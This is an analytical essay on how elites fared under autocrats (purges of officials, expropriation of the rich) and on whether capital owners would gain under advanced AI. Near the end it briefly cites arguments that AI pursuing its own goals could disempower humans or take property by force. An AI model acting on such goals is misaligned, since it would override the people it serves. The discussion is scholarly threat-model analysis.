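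Officials who left their posts were often given others. Of the eight people who headed the security police under Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus between 1994 and 2020, seven went on to other positions, including defence minister, ambassador and head of a state company, and one retired. Under Augusto Pinochet in Chile, ministers lasted an average of ten months, but nearly all received another government job. Even a death sentence did not always end a career. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire had his foreign minister, Nguza Karl-i-Bond, condemned to death in 1977, commuted the sentence, and made him foreign minister again in 1979.

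Baturo and Olar conclude that routine personnel management does more to keep autocrats in power than accounts of coups and purges suggest. They estimate that a ruler who dismissed nobody had a 6.5 percent chance of losing power in a given year, compared with 23.5 percent for one who dismissed the entire cabinet. Moving ministers between jobs had the opposite effect, with the risk falling from 12 percent when none were moved to 4 percent when all were. More dismissals were also associated with more coup attempts and slower economic growth. In July 2023, Niger's president Mohamed Bazoum decided to dismiss the head of his presidential guard, who overthrew him two days later.

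Dismissals may be linked to losing power partly because rulers already in trouble dismiss more people. Baturo and Olar's results hold when they control for protests, failed coups and several measures of a leader's strength, but they accept that such data cannot prove causation. The link disappears after a failed coup, so a purge may be worth the risk when the ruler knows that a threat is real.

Their cabinet data do not record what happened to ministers after they left, so they cannot be used to calculate the ratio of arrests to retirements. Sudduth's later dataset, described in *Purging Militaries* (2021), separates violent from nonviolent removals of military and security personnel. It covers 566 leaders between 1965 and 2005, some of whom purged no one, and records 1,007 purges. It counts a purge as violent if the ruler arrested, jailed or killed anyone. Most leaders never carried out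 a violent purge, while a few did so repeatedly. Violent purges were much more common among former soldiers and rebels who ruled for more than ten years. This may be because rulers have to be secure before they can arrest generals, or because rulers who arrest generals are also good at staying in power.

Ministers' security also depends on the type of regime. Kroeger (2018), in *Dominant Party Rule, Elections, and Cabinet Instability in African Autocracies*, argues that the leader of a dominant party cannot reshuffle ministers too often without breaking his commitments to party elites, and so tends to make large changes after elections. Personalist rulers face fewer such limits. A personalist ruler may therefore treat a minister gently for years, but only because he prefers to.

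### The Soviet Central Committee of 1934

The worst cases are far worse than these averages. In February 1934 a Soviet Communist Party congress elected a Central Committee of 139 full and candidate members. Nikita Khrushchev told the party in his secret speech of 1956 that Stalin's police had arrested and shot 98 of them, or 70 percent, mostly in 1937 and 1938. The police had also arrested 1,108 of the congress's 1,966 delegates.

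Few of the victims could have overthrown Stalin. Historians disagree about why he purged them, but he seems to have believed in many plots that did not exist. Baturo and Olar argue more generally that rulers respond to perceived threats as well as real ones. A harmless official could therefore still be in danger if Stalin believed he was a threat.

But Stalin still needed people to run the country, and in March 1939 the party elected a new Central Committee of the same size as the last. That year Leonid Brezhnev became a regional party secretary at 32, and Alexei Kosygin was put in charge of the textile industry at 34. Both owed their rapid promotion largely to the deaths of the people above them, and from 1964 they led the country. Officials were much safer under their rule. Of the 62 regional party secretaries who lost their posts between 1965 and 1976, 59 received other positions, according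 to a history that Baturo and Olar cite. The Soviet elite survived as a group throughout, even though the party had shot most of its leading officials under Stalin.

### China's military purges

In October 2022 the Chinese Communist Party appointed six officers to serve under Xi Jinping on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. By the end of January 2026, five of the six had lost their posts or were under investigation. Li Shangfu lost his job as defence minister in October 2023, and the party expelled him in June 2024. In October 2025 the party also expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission, and Miao Hua, who had overseen political loyalty in the armed forces.

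In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Zhang Youxia's father had fought alongside Xi's in the civil war, and Xi had kept him on well past the usual retirement age. Of the six officers appointed to the commission under Xi in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin, who ran its anti-corruption work, was still in good standing.

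The official charges were corruption and breaches of discipline. They may well be true, since bribery has been common in the Chinese military, but *Purging Militaries* gives Xi as an example of a leader who can present the removal of rivals as the punishment of crimes. Outsiders do not know how much of a threat, if any, these officers posed. All of them were about as close to the centre of power as a Chinese officer can get, and Xi had approved every one of them, but this gave them little protection.

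The timing also differs from that of a purge after a coup. Xi had been in power for almost eleven years when he removed Li, which is consistent with Sudduth's finding that leaders who did not take power by force purge least at the start. An officer therefore cannot rely on a decade of good relations for protection.

### Which elites were hit hardest

The most powerful insiders were generally the most exposed, if they had power of their own. This was true of founding members, officers who had led coups, and defence ministers after a failed coup. Merely commanding troops was much less dangerous, as the low rate for officers who had not led a coup suggests. Rulers seem to have weighed the harm a person could do against the loss of his services.

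But all of these people were core elites, or close to it. The studies followed ministers, junta members and senior officers, not the judges, newspaper owners or hospital owners who make up most of a country's non-core elite, so they don't show that such people were safe. Even within the armed forces, most victims of purges of more than a hundred people were middle-ranking and junior officers, because there are too few generals for purges that large. People at the top may still face the highest individual risk, even though most victims rank below them.

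### Elites who are neither dangerous nor useful

Past rulers mostly purged people who were dangerous and kept people who were useful. A ruler with loyal AI might find most elites neither dangerous nor useful, in which case these records would be a poor guide to how he would treat them.

Sudduth does not discuss this case, but the model can be extended to it. Suppose the officers have no chance of carrying out a successful coup, now or later. A purge always has some downside for the ruler, and here it would gain him nothing, so he does not purge them. He also has no reason to pay them, as in selectorate theory when the winning coalition has no members. The officers would be physically safer but would have less income and political influence.

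The years before robots make coups impossible could be much more dangerous. In the model, officers tolerate a purge because they expect to recover their strength. If a coup had a 40 percent chance of success this year and none once the robots arrived, they would gain nothing by waiting and should rebel at once. A ruler who foresaw this would want to hide the change or disarm them first. Purges and coups might therefore become more common for a few years before they became pointless. However, the model assumes that officers know how their chances are changing, and if they don't, they might fail to act.

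A secure ruler might still purge people he wrongly believed to be dangerous, as Stalin did. AI could reduce these mistakes by showing him that an official was harmless. But it could also show him every complaint the official had ever made in private, which might alarm a suspicious ruler more than having no information.

AI would also reduce the risks and losses that restrained earlier rulers from purging their officials. The International Commission of Jurists, cited by Goldring and Matthews, estimated that Francisco Macías Nguema of Equatorial Guinea had ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet murdered. His nephew, the deputy defence minister, feared that he would be next, so he overthrew Macías in 1979 and had him shot. A ruler whose army consisted of machines would not have to worry about such a coup. He would also lose little by dismissing his best economists, since AI could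 do their work. Most rulers would probably never behave like Macías, but one who did could keep doing so for longer.

Rulers would also have much less reason to give dismissed officials a comfortable exit. Lukashenko's habit of giving former security chiefs a company or an embassy makes sense if they might otherwise join the opposition, and if their successors are watching how he treats them. A ruler who feared neither the former chiefs nor their successors could stop. He might continue out of friendship, but the statistics on reshuffles are weak evidence of how often he would, because the rulers in the data had practical reasons to be kind.

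The largest difference is that if AI did the work, a ruler could leave a post empty or give it to someone with no real duties. In the past, a ruler who got rid of a minister nearly always had to appoint another, so each loss for one member of the elite was a promotion for somebody else. That is how the Soviet elite survived losing most of its leading members, and why ambitious people like Brezhnev did well out of the purges. A ruler with AI could shrink the elite without arresting anyone or speeding up departures. A cabinet of 25 that lost 22 percent of its members every year and never replaced them would have about two left after ten years.

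## What happened to the wealthy under new autocrats

Although a ruler can leave a minister's post empty, when he seizes a factory he usually keeps it running or gives it to someone else. The rich as a group may therefore own as much as before, or more, even after he has ruined many of them.

Owners can gain as a group even when most of them lose, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. Suppose 100 magnates each hold 10 units of wealth. Some years after a new ruler takes power, five hold 300 each and the other 95 hold 2 each. Their combined wealth has risen from 1,000 units to 1,690, but 95 of the 100 are poorer.

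| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five | 10 | 300 |
| Each of the other 95 | 10 | 2 |
| All 100 together | 1,000 | 1,690 |
| Average | 10 | 16.9 |

Their combined wealth has grown by 69 percent, but 95 percent of them have lost four-fifths of their money. A magnate who did not know whether he would be one of the five winners would end up with 16.9 on average, but he should probably refuse the gamble. If he values every tenfold increase equally, as the two countries did in Forethought's example, the gamble is worth the same to him as a guaranteed 2.6.

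Most of the research uses share prices, which are mainly evidence about the wealthy as a group. A share price reflects what a company is worth to its shareholders, whoever they are. If a ruler forces the founder of a steelworks to sell his shares to the ruler's cousin for a tenth of their value, and investors expect the cousin to run it equally well, the share price may not change.

### German firms with Nazi ties

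Ferguson and Voth, in *Betting on Hitler*, compared the share prices of 751 firms listed in Berlin around the time Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. They counted a firm as connected to the Nazis if its leaders had given the party money or supported it politically, for instance by signing a petition urging President Hindenburg to appoint Hitler. About one firm in seven was connected. These firms were on average five times as large as the others and made up more than half of the market's value.

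Between mid-January and mid-March, the connected firms' shares rose by 7.2 percent on average and the other firms' by 0.2 percent. The connected firms had shown no significant advantage in the previous two months, when the Nazis seemed to be in decline. Many connected firms made military supplies, but the difference remained when Ferguson and Voth controlled for likely arms suppliers and when they compared firms of similar size and industry. The German market as a whole did about as well as London's and Paris's in the first half of 1933. Investors therefore seem to have expected Hitler to favor the connected firms without being especially good for business in general.

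Firms that contributed to the Nazi Party at a meeting on 20 February 1933 gained about as much as firms with longer-standing ties to it. Hermann Göring told the businessmen there that the coming election would surely be the last for ten years, and probably for a hundred. The meeting set up a campaign fund of three million marks. A rough calculation suggests that supporting the party was a bargain, since a 7 percent gain on the connected firms with known values comes to more than 200 million marks.

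Even among connected firms, 32 percent failed to beat the market, and a rising share price did not protect shareholders themselves. The steel magnate Fritz Thyssen was an early supporter of Hitler, but he opposed the war, fled Germany in 1939, and lost his property there to the regime, which later imprisoned him.

The shares of Jewish-owned firms lagged the market by 2.4 percent up to March, a gap too small to distinguish from chance, and by 6.8 percent up to May. The owners eventually lost nearly everything. Ferguson and Voth suggest that investors may have expected non-Jewish owners to take over fairly smoothly, without much harm to profits. If so, share prices held up partly because investors did not care who owned the firms.

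### Chilean shares after the 1973 coup

In Chile, by contrast, shareholders seem to have gained as a group. Girardi and Bowles (2018), in *Institution shocks and economic outcomes*, studied the Santiago stock exchange under Salvador Allende, a socialist who narrowly won the presidency in September 1970. Share prices fell by 22 percent on the first trading day after the election and by almost half within the month. The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973, and when the exchange reopened six days later, its index rose by about 80 percent in one day, or 67 percent after inflation.

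On that first day, shares rose on average in all eleven sectors that Girardi and Bowles examined, from 19 percent in the smallest category to 141 percent in banking and insurance. Companies that were sensitive to growth or employed a lot of labour did not gain more than others, as they should have if investors had mainly expected faster growth or lower wages. Girardi and Bowles conclude that investors were reacting to the end of a threat to private ownership.

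This is good evidence that a dictatorship can benefit owners as a class and most of them individually. However, the first day's rise recovered only part of what shareholders had lost since Allende's election, because a price that has fallen by almost half has to nearly double to recover. Shareholders also gained relative to a government that was nationalising companies, so an American billionaire whose property is already secure could not expect a similar gain from a coup.

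### Foreign companies and secret coups

Foreign owners sometimes had a powerful government's support. In *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, Dube, Kaplan and Naidu examined attempts by the CIA and its allies to overthrow governments in Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile that had taken property from multinational companies. They used declassified documents to find the days on which officials had secretly approved a coup or set aside at least $1 million for one, then looked at how the companies' share prices changed.

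In the four days after a coup was secretly approved, a company that had lost all its assets to the targeted government could expect its shares to rise by 9.4 percent. The public did not know about these approvals, so someone was evidently trading on leaks. In total, the secret approvals raised prices about three times as much as the coups themselves. There was no effect for Cuba, where the plans were badly kept secrets.

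When these coups succeeded, the new governments always restored the companies' property. But these were American, British and Belgian companies whose governments had helped install the new rulers. Local landowners had no such sponsor, and we can't infer how they fared from the share prices of foreign multinationals.

### Why a dictator takes from the old rich

Expropriation is when a ruler or state takes private property without full payment. Albertus and Menaldo (2012) argue in *If You're Against Them You're With Us* that it can help a dictator survive, even though it frightens investors and makes enemies of rich people. A new dictator owes his position to an organisation, such as an army or party, whose members fear that he will abandon them and ally himself with the existing economic elite. By taking that elite's property, he gives up that potential ally and shows his backers that he will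 have to rely on them.

*A Signaling Model of Autocratic Expropriation* treats expropriation as a game between a dictator and his backers, who do not know whether he is loyal. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the army's full confidence is worth 50 to a general who has just taken power. If he seized the landowners' estates, a loyal general would lose 30 through lost harvests and resistance. A disloyal one would lose 70, because he would also alienate the people he planned to turn to later. Only a loyal general would gain from the seizure, so the officers can infer from it that he is loyal. If even a loyal general would lose 60, neither type would seize the estates, and the officers would learn nothing about his loyalty.

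Albertus and Menaldo tested the theory on Latin American dictators in the second half of the twentieth century and found that those who expropriated tended to last longer. The causation could partly run the other way, since a dictator who already feels secure can more safely offend the rich. Albertus, in *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy*, adds evidence from the 15,000 land expropriations under Peru's military government between 1968 and 1980. He argues that taking land from the most powerful owners both destroyed potential rivals and gave the government something to distribute to people who might otherwise have organised against it.

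In this theory, landowners suffer because they could be an alternative source of support for the dictator, so the army wants proof that he has broken with them. A ruler with a loyal robot army would have nobody to reassure and would lose this motive, though he might still want the land. In the years before he was secure, however, he would need the confidence of a few commanders, engineers or AI executives, who might be just as suspicious of his friendships with billionaires as Peru's officers were of the landowners.

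### Russia from Yukos to the wartime seizures

Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who controlled the oil company Yukos, was the richest man in Russia in 2003. He financed opposition parties and had challenged Vladimir Putin about corruption at a televised meeting. The authorities arrested him that October, and he spent ten years in prison. The government sent Yukos enormous tax bills and auctioned its main production unit, which the state oil company Rosneft ended up owning.

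Forbes counted 17 Russian billionaires in 2003 and 87 in 2008. Much of the increase came from rising oil prices, but the destruction of Yukos did not stop other tycoons from getting richer. They had learned to stay out of politics unless Putin invited them in.

The seizures since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 have affected many more owners. OSW's *Putin's elite divides the spoils in Russia* says their total value is virtually impossible to estimate because there is no central register and courts hear some cases in private. According to *No one is safe* (2026), the Ukrainian outlet NV's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the seizures have affected hundreds of companies worth more than 7 trillion roubles, or about $84 billion. Seizures made up 40 percent of the value of all Russian mergers and acquisitions in 2026, up from 7 percent in 2024.

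The largest seizure so far appears to be of assets linked to Vadim Moshkovich, founder of the agricultural company Rusagro. The Moscow Times' *Russia Confiscates $7.6Bln in Assets in Largest Nationalization Yet* (2026) puts their value at 550 billion roubles. Prosecutors accused Moshkovich of illegally combining business with his seat in the upper house of parliament between 2006 and 2014, which he denied. The Straits Times' *Wealthy Russians see empires crumble as Putin seizes assets* (2026) reports that some of his connections asked Putin to intervene and that Putin declined. An affiliate of a state-owned bank was managing the farms within days of the court's decision.

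Moshkovich's old seat in parliament had once been an advantage. Putin's government used friendly businessmen to extend its influence in the regions and let them lobby for their companies in return. But in 2024 the Constitutional Court ruled that a ten-year time limit did not protect the property of officials designated as corrupt, so any tycoon who had ever held office became vulnerable. Konstantin Strukov, a gold-mining magnate, had spent more than two decades in a regional parliament for Putin's party and received a high state honour in 2021, but he lost his companies in 2025.

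These cases went through the courts, with charges and judgments. The American Economic Association's *The economics of autocratic legalism* (2023) describes research by Dan Cao and Roger Lagunoff, who suggest that modern autocrats' ability to appear to govern lawfully may help explain how they redistribute property in Russia and China. Autocrats may therefore use the same law that establishes an owner's title to take the property away.

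One researcher quoted by NV estimates that more than 90 percent of the confiscated assets end up with state corporations or Putin's longtime friends. In Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian state seizes assets worth over €25bn from privately owned companies* (2025), the economist Elina Rybakova describes the redistribution as a way to buy the loyalty of regional power groups. Selectorate theory would predict this when a ruler's supporters expect private goods and there is less money to go round.

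Even so, Russia is far from the example in which 95 percent of magnates lose. Forbes counted 117 Russian billionaires in 2021, the year before the invasion, 83 in 2022, and 140 in 2025, when their combined wealth was about $580 billion. The seizures equal roughly a seventh of that wealth, and some of the seized assets belonged to foreign companies and smaller owners. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *In russia, the Scale of Nationalization in 2025 Broke All Records* (2026) names two billionaires besides Moshkovich and Strukov who lost major assets in 2025, the owners of Domodedovo airport and the food company KDV. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has reason to stress such losses, but even its list is short. These four prominent victims equal about 3 percent of the number on Forbes's 2025 list. There are certainly others, but most of the very rich seem to have kept their fortunes.

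The wealthy have lost much more in political influence and safety than in living standards. According to NV, reports emerged in October 2026 that Russia's richest people, alarmed by the seizures, had "voluntarily" given hundreds of billions of roubles to the state. A billionaire who feels obliged to make such a gift still lives well, but he has little political say and cannot be sure of his safety.

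### Detentions in Saudi Arabia

In November 2017, soon after Mohammed bin Salman became crown prince of Saudi Arabia, the authorities rounded up princes, ministers and businessmen and held many of them in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. The government called it a campaign against corruption. It later said that it had summoned 381 people, some only as witnesses, and that 87 had agreed to hand over property and cash worth more than 400 billion riyals (about $107 billion), which would average $1.2 billion each. The government did not publish the terms, so outsiders cannot check the total.

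The best-known detainee was Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, the country's richest private investor. His cousin had him detained in a hotel, but he was free within three months and kept control of his company. Forbes estimated his fortune at $18.7 billion in 2017 and $16.5 billion in 2025, a loss of about 12%. Others did worse. The Bin Laden family had to give the state more than a third of its construction company, and one detainee, a general, died in custody.

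The detentions changed the owners' political position more than their wealth. Before 2017, a rich prince could hope to play one branch of the royal family against another. Afterwards, he knew the crown prince could detain any of the owners and that no relative or foreign business partner would prevent it.

### China's entrepreneurs since 2020

Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, criticised the country's financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Ten days later, they halted the stock-market debut of his payments company, Ant, which was about to raise more than $34 billion. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion the next year, and in 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant. By then his fortune had roughly halved. He disappeared from public life for a time, but he remained a free man and a multibillionaire, and in February 2025 he attended a meeting that Xi Jinping held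 with leading entrepreneurs.

Other owners lost more without having offended anyone. In July 2021 the government banned companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit. Larry Chen, the founder of one of the largest tutoring companies, was worth more than $15 billion at the start of the year and a few hundred million dollars by the end of July. His shares had already fallen far before the ban, but the ban ended any hope of recovery. The government was changing its education policy, not seizing his company, and he had no way to make it reconsider.

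The number of billionaires in mainland China fell from 626 in 2021 to 450 in 2025, by Forbes's count. A property slump and falling share prices explain much of this, so Xi's treatment of entrepreneurs can't explain the whole decline. But China differs from Russia in that the group itself shrank, in addition to some of its best-known members losing out.

In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, the political scientist José Kaire (2026) offers a theory of why autocrats treat business owners so differently. He argues that free-market reforms threaten party officials and officers because they can create a new business class that later demands a share of power. If these insiders are strong, a leader who wants reform has to compensate them, often by repressing outsiders. Mexico's presidents, for example, cracked down on an opposition they had long tolerated to reassure their party while they opened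 the economy. If the insiders are weak, the leader does not need to compensate them. Kaire found that human rights abuses increased in about half of all autocracies after they liberalised.

Kaire's theory is about liberalisation rather than economic policy in general, but he thinks AI could have a related effect. New industries give a leader a chance to gain new allies and so weaken established ones. In China, one of Xi's closest associates leads the commission that oversees science and technology, and the state promotes AI companies that share Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. If the new tycoons owe their success to Xi, he can rely less on everyone else. Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this will go.

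This suggests that AI could endanger the old rich well before it can replace anyone. If an AI billionaire gives the ruler money, surveillance and prestige, the ruler needs a property developer less, even if his number of supporters stays the same.

### What protected fortunes and what AI would change

Owners were often safe because they were useful. Pinochet needed private companies to revive the economy, and Hitler needed industrialists to rearm Germany. Xi welcomed Ma back after growth had slowed, when he wanted private businesses to invest. AI would weaken this protection if it could run companies as well as their owners do. A state bank was able to take over the management of Moshkovich's farms within days, which suggests that the protection was never very strong for businesses that others know how to manage. A founder whose company depends on his own judgement is in a better position,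 but he would lose that advantage if AI could make better decisions than he does.

A ruler's need for investment also protects owners. When a ruler seizes one company, other owners become less willing to invest, and NV reports that Russia's confiscations have deterred even Chinese investors. Putin has evidently accepted this, but it gives most rulers a reason to take from only a few people. A ruler whose AI systems could build and finance new factories would lose less by frightening investors, so this reason for respecting property rights would be weaker.

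Assets abroad protect an owner's living standard, since a ruler can't easily seize a house in London, but they do much less to protect the property the owner leaves at home. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The vampire state* (2024) reports that the owners of about half of the businesses seized in Russia lived abroad, and the anti-corruption researcher Ilya Shumanov thought their absence was one of the main reasons for the seizures. Other countries can also freeze foreign assets, as they did to rich Russians after 2022. AI might help a ruler find hidden accounts, but he would still need another government's cooperation to take the money in them. Foreign assets would therefore still protect their owners fairly well if the ruler controlled only one country, but would offer little protection if his AI also let him dominate the others.

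Personal ties seem to have mattered most in Russia. The Straits Times reports that most tycoons who lost their assets had weaker connections to the Kremlin than the country's top businessmen. AI would not directly weaken a ruler's friendships, but a ruler can have only a limited number of them, and Strukov's medal shows that someone can have a record of loyalty without being a friend.

A friendship with the ruler also lasts only as long as he stays in power. *Personalist Property* (2023) finds that personalist leaders are no more likely than other autocrats to expropriate foreign investors. It also looks at changes of leader caused by terminal illness or an accident, because their timing has little to do with the investors. The risk of expropriation rose during these transitions only if the departing leader had been personalist. Without a party that can pass it on, an arrangement with one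 leader has to be made again with his successor, who may have friends of his own.

The woman who owns $4.4 billion worth of hospitals would have very little of this protection. She cannot move her hospitals abroad, other people could manage them, and she has never met the ruler. Without courts to protect her, she could rely only on any money she had already moved abroad and on the ruler not wanting her hospitals.

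## The case that owners of capital would win as a class

The hospital owner's position would be very different if the courts went on protecting her. AI and robots could do the work for which she now pays thousands of people, and nobody could take the profits from her. This is the best reason to expect today's wealthy to gain as a class, and the argument has four premises of its own:

1. AI and robots become able to do nearly all work.
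2. As a result, the capital share, which is the part of national income that goes to owners of assets and not to workers, rises towards 100 percent.
3. Today's wealthy own most of the assets that AI will make valuable.
4. The law continues to protect what they own.

Nearly all income would then go to people who are already rich, and later to their heirs.

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the fullest version of this argument, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, in December 2025. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that wealth tends to become more concentrated with each generation, because the rich save more than other people and earn higher returns. They conclude that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a world with advanced AI and robots.

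### Complements and substitutes

A delivery firm with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh van, since nobody is free to drive it. As vans become plentiful, each one earns less and drivers can demand more. Economists call these vans and drivers gross complements. If the vans can drive themselves, they become gross substitutes for drivers, because the eleventh van is about as useful as the tenth and the firm can keep buying vans without hiring anyone.

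In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) attributes the difference to how strongly firms react to prices. Suppose wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, owners' income rises by about 9 percent relative to workers' income, because 1.20 divided by 1.10 is about 1.09. If firms use only 5 percent more equipment per worker, owners' relative income falls by about 5 percent. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage change in equipment per worker divided by the percentage change in relative prices, so it is 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Accumulating capital raises capital's share of income only if the elasticity is above 1.

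Most estimates of the past elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They compare past owners of capital to a few people who own all the oases in a desert. If the owners dig new oases until the desert becomes a swamp, the price of water falls so much that their combined income drops, even though they have far more to sell, and everyone else benefits. Capital's share of income in rich countries has historically stayed between 20 and 40 percent. However, robots that needed no workers would remain valuable as they multiplied, and nearly all income would go to their owners.

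Albrecht finds a large rise in the capital share plausible but doubts that it would reach 100 percent. For that to happen, human work would have to become worthless at every task, or capital would have to accumulate forever. Rapid progress makes endless accumulation harder because it makes machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want 3 percent on top of that, a new machine has to earn 33 percent a year, however many machines already exist. If returns fell below that level, people would stop adding capital, and the capital share might settle at 60 or 70 percent.

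The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that human work will lose its value. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he points out that the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81 percent in 1810 to about 1 percent two centuries later, and that people moved into new jobs that paid much better. He expects people to keep paying other humans for art, entertainment and companionship.

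These objections matter a great deal to workers, but less to the question of whether most elites would lose. Even if the capital share only doubled, from 35 to 70 percent, owners as a class would receive a far larger share of output.

### Who owns the capital

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. According to Trammell and Patel, it is currently 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

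But rich and poor households own different kinds of assets. Poorer households that own anything tend to own part of a house, while the rich own companies. The Gini coefficient for publicly traded shares appears to be well over 0.9, with the richest 1 percent of households owning 54 percent of them and the poorer half owning 1 percent.

These figures support the claim that the wealthy would gain as a class. They are weaker evidence that generals and senior officials would gain, because those groups would benefit only through their savings.

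### Equal fortunes that drift apart

The blogger L Rudolf L reached a similar conclusion in an essay about capital after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any job a person can. Scott Alexander summarises and answers the essay in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. L Rudolf L argues that AI would do even the work of founding companies, so nobody could get rich through talent. Everyone would have about equally good AI investment advice and would earn about the same return. Shares in AI companies might create some new trillionaires just before AGI, but after that the distribution of wealth would stay roughly fixed.

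But if returns differ even moderately, it does not stay fixed. Suppose, with invented growth rates, that the hospital owner's $4.4 billion grows by 20 percent a year while another investor's $4.4 billion in private AI companies grows by 30 percent.

| Years | Hospital owner ($ billion) | AI investor ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 27 | 61 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 169 | 836 | 5.0 |
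| 30 | 1,044 | 11,528 | 11.0 |

She becomes a trillionaire, but her share of their combined wealth falls from half to about 8 percent. This could happen even if she earned the same 30 percent a year as the other investor, because spending a third of that return would leave her fortune growing by 20 percent a year.

Differences like these exist today, but when the thrifty rich accumulate capital, they also lower returns and raise wages, which limits how far inequality can grow. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to remove that limit. They think a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back, and nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who start out richest, save the most, invest for long-run growth and find ways to make their heirs do the same.

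Investing for long-run growth also means taking the right amount of risk. Suppose each year an owner can stake any part of his fortune on a venture that is equally likely to double the stake or halve it. His fortune stays the same if he never stakes anything, and typically also if he always stakes everything, because each halving cancels a doubling. If he always stakes half, he gains 50 percent in a good year and loses 25 percent in a bad one, which averages about 6 percent growth a year over a long period. Half is the optimal stake under the Kelly rule, a formula for making wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run.

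Trammell and Patel report that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest in roughly this way will almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth eventually. A cautious family trust and a reckless entrepreneur would both be left with a negligible share.

Even if all the premises of this argument are true, some of the rich would therefore fare much better than others. Most would become much richer than they are now, and most would also lose most of their share of total wealth. The wealthy would win as a class in the sense that the eventual winners would come from among them.

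### Houses, land and private companies

The kind of asset matters as well. A house isn't used to make computers, robots or energy. The price of the median American house, about $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which Trammell and Patel take as a sign that most of a house's value comes from the building and from being near other people. They expect both to matter less in an automated economy. Land could become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories start to fill it, but payments for all natural resources now make up only about 5 percent of global income, and Trammell and Patel think this share may stay low for a long time.

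They expect young private companies built around AI to grow fastest. New firms often grow very quickly before they sell shares to the public, and during that time only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. One reason is that more of a firm's value now lies in technology that outsiders cannot assess and that would lose value if made public. Only large investors can send experts to examine it. If a few people ended up with nearly all the wealth, companies would also have little reason to go public, because everyone else would have hardly any money to invest.

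The owner of a supermarket chain might fall behind even if the chain stayed profitable. She could sell part of it and invest in AI companies, but she would have to pick the right ones or know someone who could get her a stake. AI might make this easier by helping investors value such companies or pool their money.

Early AI companies are not a safe investment either. Alexander notes that IBM did not get rich from the computing revolution, nor Yahoo from the internet. He regards the chip designer Nvidia as a good bet for the early stages, but it sells intellectual work, which a sufficiently capable AI could replace. Trammell and Patel add that most of the growth made possible by railways went to people who shipped goods on them rather than to their owners.

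### The landowners who lost their position

Owners have lost out before without anyone seizing their property. Beren Millidge, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, asks why the landed aristocracy did so badly out of the Industrial Revolution. At the start, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and industry needed enormous investment. Within one or two centuries, the aristocrats had become a minor force at best, even in many countries that had no violent revolution.

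Millidge thinks this happened partly because factories and railways were new kinds of capital. Landowners knew what a field would yield but not what a factory would earn, so they could neither choose the best ventures nor charge industrialists the full value of the land. Many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they hardly needed aristocratic money. An investor today can buy a fund that holds every large listed company but cannot buy a piece of every start-up.

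The original owners' share of wealth can keep shrinking as they get richer, even if newcomers take only a minority of the gains. Suppose the original owners have all the wealth, it grows tenfold, and newcomers receive 30 percent of the increase. The original owners then have 7.3 times as much as before but only 73 percent of the total. If the same thing happens again, with the first newcomers now among the existing owners, the original owners' share falls to 53 percent. After five rounds, they are about 20,000 times richer than at the start and own 21 percent of the total.

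Millidge worries that humans would lose out to AI systems with money of their own. If the systems obey their controllers, the same process would instead favour whoever founds and runs the new companies. Trammell and Patel expect this turnover in wealth to stop once AI does the work of entrepreneurs, because investors who own the software would not have to give it shares. They are probably right about the long run, but during the transition a few founders could still overtake most existing fortunes.

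Millidge also argues that shareholders have little control over companies. Managers know far more about the business, and an investor with stakes in hundreds of firms cannot watch any one of them closely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a model that would spread ownership widely, in which one American company develops AGI and people and governments around the world buy its shares. Even this model allows for several classes of shares with different voting rights, so some owners could receive dividends but have very little say in the company.

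### Whether property rights would hold

Critics attack the premise about law most. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but says that several of those premises are hidden. One is that everyone will respect claims to private property indefinitely and at unlimited scale, even if someone claims to own a galaxy. He also notes that their essay relies on secure property but then recommends taxing it heavily, which he calls "kind of the central 'nice' case of not respecting private property".

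Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI with fantastic abilities still subject to property law as people understood it in 2025. If AI did bring great abundance, he would expect ideas about property to change considerably.

*On Owning Galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that property always depends on somebody's power to defend it. The Aztecs were rich but weaker than the Spanish, who took their gold. The post is mainly about AI that pursues its own goals, as are many of Mowshowitz's objections, but both critics also consider AI that obeys a few people. Mowshowitz writes that if a small group kept control of superintelligent AI, that group would decide what happened to everything else.

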